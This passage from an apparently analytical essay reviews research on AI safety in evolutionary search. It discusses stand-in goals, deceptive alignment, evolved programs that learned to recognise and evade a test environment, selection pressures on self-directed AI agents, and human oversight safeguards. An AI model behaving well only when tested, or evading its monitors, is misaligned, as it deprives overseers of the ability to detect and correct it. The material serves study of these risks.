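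5. When the situation changes, the agent can remain capable while it pursues the stand-in.

A small model supports the claim that agents would do their own searching. Suppose the outer search can spend P units of effort, where each unit halves the number of candidates still under consideration. The agent will face N situations, each of which needs a completely different way of acting. An agent that can do x units of searching for itself costs the outer search f(x) units to build. The outer search divides its remaining effort among the N situations, so the total effort applied to each one is:

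(P − f(x)) / N + x

The table uses P = 1,000 and compares a set of fixed rules with an agent that takes 100 units to build and does 10 units of its own searching.

| Situations | Effort per situation, fixed rules | Effort per situation, agent that searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 910 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.9 |

Internal searching does better once N exceeds f(x)/x, which is 10 here. This fits the contrast between tic-tac-toe, where a few fixed rules give perfect play, and chess, where strong programs look ahead through possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications. Assuming that the situations have nothing in common favors internal searching, since a rule that works in half of them would make fixed rules much more competitive.

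The search must also be able to reach an agent that plans through small improvements. Half of a planning procedure may be no better than none, in which case the search would have to cross the same kind of gap as on the Jump benchmark. Hubinger and colleagues expect most searches to favour simple programs, which would help because a short planning procedure can replace a long list of rules. But genetic programming often doesn't favour simple programs. Langdon and Banzhaf's programs grew to millions of nodes on a problem that needs only 15.

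Several goals can fit the same tests, as with the robot whose ball always lay beside the door. If someone moved the ball, a controller that steers towards doors would reach the door as skilfully as before.

More informative tests don't always help. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent scores points for light. The delay shows that the points come from the lamp. But an agent that values button presses and one that values light will both press the button as often as they can, so selection on behaviour can't favour one over the other.

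Hubinger and colleagues argue that a search may produce agents with the wrong goal because stand-ins for the specified objective are often easier to use. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of reproducing twenty years later, a calculation that a child who wants to avoid pain can skip. They also argue that if many goals fit the tests and only one is right, most agents that score well will have a wrong one. This argument is weaker, because a search doesn't choose among the goals at random and may find the specified objective first if it is the simplest.

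The stand-in causes trouble when pursuing it no longer achieves the specified objective. A cleaning robot that values dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean well as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust. If it discovers a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil. In a more worrying variant, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a very capable agent works out which behavior scores well and behaves that way only because doing so serves its own goal.

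They offered this as theory and thought that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous optimisers. An experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, described by Lehman and colleagues, supports the later steps but not the first. The researchers evolved neural networks that were meant to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. The objects always alternated between food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had just been rewarded. In a random sequence with equal numbers of both, that rule would be right only about half the time. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order.

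Selection had thus kept a substitute for the intended skill, but the substitute was a simple rule that involved no planning towards a goal. More varied tests expose such substitutes, but they may have a drawback in stronger searches. By the model above, they also raise N, which makes an agent that does its own searching more useful. A search like POET, which keeps inventing new courses, would have both effects.

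### Selection for whatever spreads

Charles Ofria worked with computer programs that copied themselves and could copy faster if they performed certain tasks. He wanted to study how they evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent them from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise.

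According to Lehman and colleagues, the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. When Ofria made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, programs evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors.

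A difference between the test and the normal environment was enough for selection to produce evasion, even though the programs did not plan to deceive anyone and nobody had rewarded evasion. The same process could in principle act on AI systems that compete to remain in use.

Dan Hendrycks made the best-known version of that argument in 2023. Boudry and Friederich describe it in *The Selfish Machine?* to criticise it. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and the copies inherit the difference. Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive economy meet these conditions. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, he concluded that advanced AI would become selfish too.

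Boudry and Friederich reply that domestic animals meet the same conditions, yet breeders can select for docility and obedience. People decide which AI systems to copy, move improvements freely from one line to another, and make large planned changes, so AI development resembles breeding more than evolution in the wild. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision would be very dangerous.

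*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic rather than dominant. Sycophancy is still a worry, because it is itself a kind of stand-in goal. An agent that seeks approval will usually help its users, but it will serve them badly when they approve of something that doesn't help them. Boudry and Friederich mention, but don't address, a separate argument that staying in operation and acquiring resources would help an agent with almost any goal. If that is right, an agent could seek power without natural selection for it.

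Who controls reproduction is a central question in this debate. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three recommend that human control over the reproduction of AI systems be centralised and complete.

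*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models partial control. In its simplest case, people reduce the number of copies made by agents they judge to be self-directed, and the type with the highest growth factor takes over. Suppose, for illustration, that self-directed agents make 1.5 copies per round and compliant ones make 1.2, and that people block 40% of the copies made by each self-directed agent they detect. The growth factor of self-directed agents falls to 0.9 if people detect all of them, but only to 1.35 if people detect a quarter, which is still enough for them to take over. People must detect more than half of the self-directed agents for the compliant ones to take over.

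Ofria's experiment suggests that the detection rate would not stay fixed. A test that removes the agents it detects selects for agents it misses. This weakens the comparison with domestic animals, since a breeder may select for the appearance of docility.

### Safeguards for open-ended search

In ordinary searches, these problems do little harm because the agent's environment is so limited. Lehman (2019) points out in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that researchers usually evolve robots in bare simulated rooms that contain nothing a robot could damage. When a robot exploits a loophole there, the researchers lose only time, because they can correct the scoring and start again. They couldn't safely do that if the robot were evolving in an office full of people.

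Open-ended search gives designers less control from the start. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) compare what designers ultimately want with the incentives they build into the search. In an ordinary search, the incentive follows directly from the aim, so designers who want a better classifier reward higher accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive may be only a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to the desired result. For example, designers might reward survival in the hope of getting intelligence. Agents that can learn may then acquire incentives of their own.

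Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the resulting tension between creativity and control with two imagined societies that want to develop a certain technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, so it makes many discoveries, possibly including new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may study and share, which prevents some dangerous discoveries but also many useful ones.

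Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. An open-ended system must, by definition, keep surprising its observers, so people can't check in advance whether its future results will be safe. Sheth and colleagues conclude that such a system can't have safety, speed and novelty all at once.

The definition doesn't quite support this conclusion, because unpredictable results aren't necessarily dangerous. For example, nobody can predict the next million games of chess, but they will be harmless. The danger depends on how much the results can affect. The trade-off is more convincing for systems that write software or design molecules, where a new result could do harm and someone has to examine it.

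The three papers propose many safeguards, and each takes something from the search.

| Safeguard | Proposed in | Cost to the search |
|---|---|---|
| People choose which candidates reproduce | Lehman; Ecoffet and colleagues | Human time, and fatigue |
| A model trained on human judgements does most of the choosing | Lehman; Ecoffet and colleagues | A new score to exploit |
| Cheap monitors check everything and refer doubtful results upwards | Sheth and colleagues | Compute for every candidate |
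| New results may differ only so much from earlier safe ones | Sheth and colleagues | Smaller steps, blocked stepping stones |
| A cap on complexity keeps results understandable | Sheth and colleagues | Loss of anything people can't yet follow |
| The search must fill desired cells of a MAP-Elites grid without finding good solutions for forbidden ones | Ecoffet and colleagues | Loss of routes through forbidden cells |

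Human selection is the most direct safeguard but the least practical at scale. Some of the MAP-Elites runs described earlier tested 20 million candidates, and one person spending ten seconds on each would need about 28 working years. A trained model of human judgement removes most of that work, but it then becomes the fitness function, and a strong search may exploit its errors just as GenProg exploited the errors in its tests.

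Restricting what a search may explore can also block designs that the restriction wasn't aimed at. In MAP-Elites, the fastest robot can descend from a slow, awkward one, so a rule that excludes the awkward design also excludes its descendants. Sheth and colleagues argue that a search remains open-ended in whatever space the rules leave, but this is true only if that space is inexhaustible. A safety rule that confined a search as tightly as the course descriptions confined the original POET would make it saturate too.

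The evidence on whether people can steer such a search is mixed. Ecoffet and colleagues note that breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, which suggests that later selection can reshape what evolution has produced. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest devastated local ecosystems and failed to control the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues propose restarting open-ended searches many times from the same saved state to measure how far the outcomes diverge. If the outcomes diverge little, designers could use small trial runs to predict what a large one will produce.

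None of the papers claims to have solved the problem. Lehman leaves open whether safety methods for ordinary machine learning would apply to a search with no explicit objective. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge the view that restrictions would slow research for little benefit because present systems are too weak to do much harm. Whether that view holds depends on how soon the searches become much stronger.

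### The analogy with human evolution

Natural selection produced people whose goals differ from what it selected for. It favoured people who passed on their genes, through their own children or those of relatives. Few people aim to do this. They want food, sex, company and comfort, which in the past usually led to surviving children. People now use contraception to have sex without reproducing. Ecoffet and colleagues add that in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

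Human evolution closely matches the argument about stand-in goals. Human brains plan, and selection acted on what people did, whatever their reasons. A desire to spread one's genes would have been hard to evolve, because early humans couldn't discover that genes existed and would have needed an inborn idea of them. Hunger and sexual desire were simpler and worked nearly as well until the environment changed. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

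The AI researcher Quintin Pope gave it that scrutiny in the essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), also published as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become far more general and the methods that kept its goals in check stop working. Supporters of the idea point out that humans went from stone tools to modern technology very quickly by evolutionary standards.

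Pope answers that evolution produced brains that learn, but without culture, almost all of that learning is lost when the individual dies. A brain that makes two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of that learning, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Human abilities could therefore improve suddenly once people began to pass on what they knew. AI developers already put most of their compute into the learning itself, so they have no comparable source of sudden improvement.

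He makes a similar objection about goals. Each human brain starts afresh and learns from its own surroundings, so modern people who like ice cream learned to like it by eating it. In machine learning terms, ancestral and modern humans are two different training runs. The usual worry about AI concerns a single trained system that meets new situations, so the human case isn't an example of it.

Pope argues that developers would repeat evolution's result for the same reasons only if they built an inner learner whose reward does not refer to human values, gave it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process, and left it entirely unsupervised. He thinks no sensible developer would do this, if only because it would waste compute.

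Pope's objection is strong against anyone who argues directly from contraception to a language model trained by gradient descent. It is weaker against evolutionary search, which can have the two-level structure he describes. The food-and-poison networks, for example, evolved over generations and were supposed to learn within their lifetimes. His argument therefore limits the analogy to searches that evolve learners, and gives a reason to doubt that anyone will run such searches on a very large scale.

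His critics also dispute the conclusion. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that a full explanation of one event in human history doesn't make evolution irrelevant to every other argument. If it did, people would have to give up most arguments from past cases.

Another reply changes the analogy to meet the objection. In this version, an intelligent designer, not evolution, wrote the brain's learning procedure and inborn drives 100,000 years ago, and tested early humans in Africa to check that they reproduced well. The designer corresponds to an AI developer, and a human lifetime to training. If she returned today, she would find people using contraception, playing video games instead of exploring, and taking drugs to change the drives she gave them. She would be surprised even though every modern brain had learned from its own surroundings, because human inventions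 had kept changing those surroundings.

This version is harder to dismiss, but it leaves out two important differences between the designer and AI developers. She left her creations unwatched for 100,000 years, whereas developers can monitor an AI, inspect it and retrain it. She could also convey what she wanted only through crude drives such as pain and hunger, while a language model has learned a lot from people's writing about what they want. Pessimists respond that an AI can know what people want without wanting it too, and that an agent which keeps making discoveries will eventually face choices that no earlier test covered. Studying present systems can't settle this disagreement if, as the pessimists believe, those systems don't yet learn independently for long enough.

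Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to this style of argument. They complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on vague theory illustrated by parables and analogies. Human evolution does show that selection can produce a planner whose goals differ from what it selected for. But it is a single case, so it can't show how often this happens or how large the difference will be.

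The difference also need not be bad. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what people value, including art, justice and love for its own sake, depends on people not aiming to maximise reproduction. However, this is a judgement by human standards. People who build AI by search would be in evolution's position, and the AI might be equally pleased to have escaped the objective they chose.

### Where the agent's goals would come from

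If search saturates early, the more serious of these possibilities never arise, because an agent needs considerable ability to plan towards a stand-in goal and more to hide one. The evidence for early saturation comes mostly from searches that started with nothing. Geb's most complex agents gained fewer than two genes each time both its limits doubled, and POET's best walkers could still only cross rough ground. Exploiting a loophole doesn't require such ability, since a tower can do it by falling over. A weak search can therefore still produce a harmful result if people trust its score and put the product in charge of something important.

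Searches in which a language model writes the changes have advanced much further, but most of the ability comes from the model. An unevolved coding agent with GPT-5 mini scored higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 80 iterations. Selection contributed little information. Even if the search had picked each of the 80 parents from 80 candidates, its choices would have supplied only about 500 bits, roughly enough to store one line of text. That could be enough to pick out a tendency the model already has, but not to build the understanding that a complicated goal requires. The agents received more information through the logs of failed tasks, but a language model interpreted those logs.

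Such an agent's goals therefore probably come largely from its language model, though this is an inference from where its abilities come from. The experiments on self-editing agents mainly measured success at tasks, not whether the agents kept the model's goals. The work on misevolution gives a reason for doubt, since stored strategies weakened a model's refusals without any change to its weights. Gradient descent selected the model's weights for the outputs they produced, so the argument about stand-in goals also applies to the model's training, before any evolutionary search begins.

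Selection on outcomes shapes most of an agent's behaviour when a search evolves the agent from random weights, or runs for so long that little of the original model's behaviour remains. Stand-in goals are then a greater concern, because the agent has little or no knowledge of people's wishes from earlier training on human text. This condition also has the least evidence. Evolution alone has trained networks that play Atari games and predict characters, but nobody has shown that these networks plan towards goals of their own. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models to give short answers, the evolution strategy avoided the nonsense that reinforcement learning sometimes produced, so selection on outcomes doesn't always lead to more exploitation of a score than other training does.

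Selection for spreading would also require AI systems that influence their own copying. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will decide, at least initially, which systems receive computing power and therefore which lineages grow. As long as they do, the systems that spread will be the ones people choose to run, including any that only appear to deserve the computing power.

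Researchers could help separate the model's influence on an agent's goals from that of selection by running the same search from several language models with measurably different tendencies. They would then test the resulting agents in situations where pursuing the score and pursuing a likely stand-in for it lead to different actions. The models would be the main source of the agents' goals if the agents differed in the same ways as their original models, while selection would be the main source if the agents all came to pursue the same stand-in.
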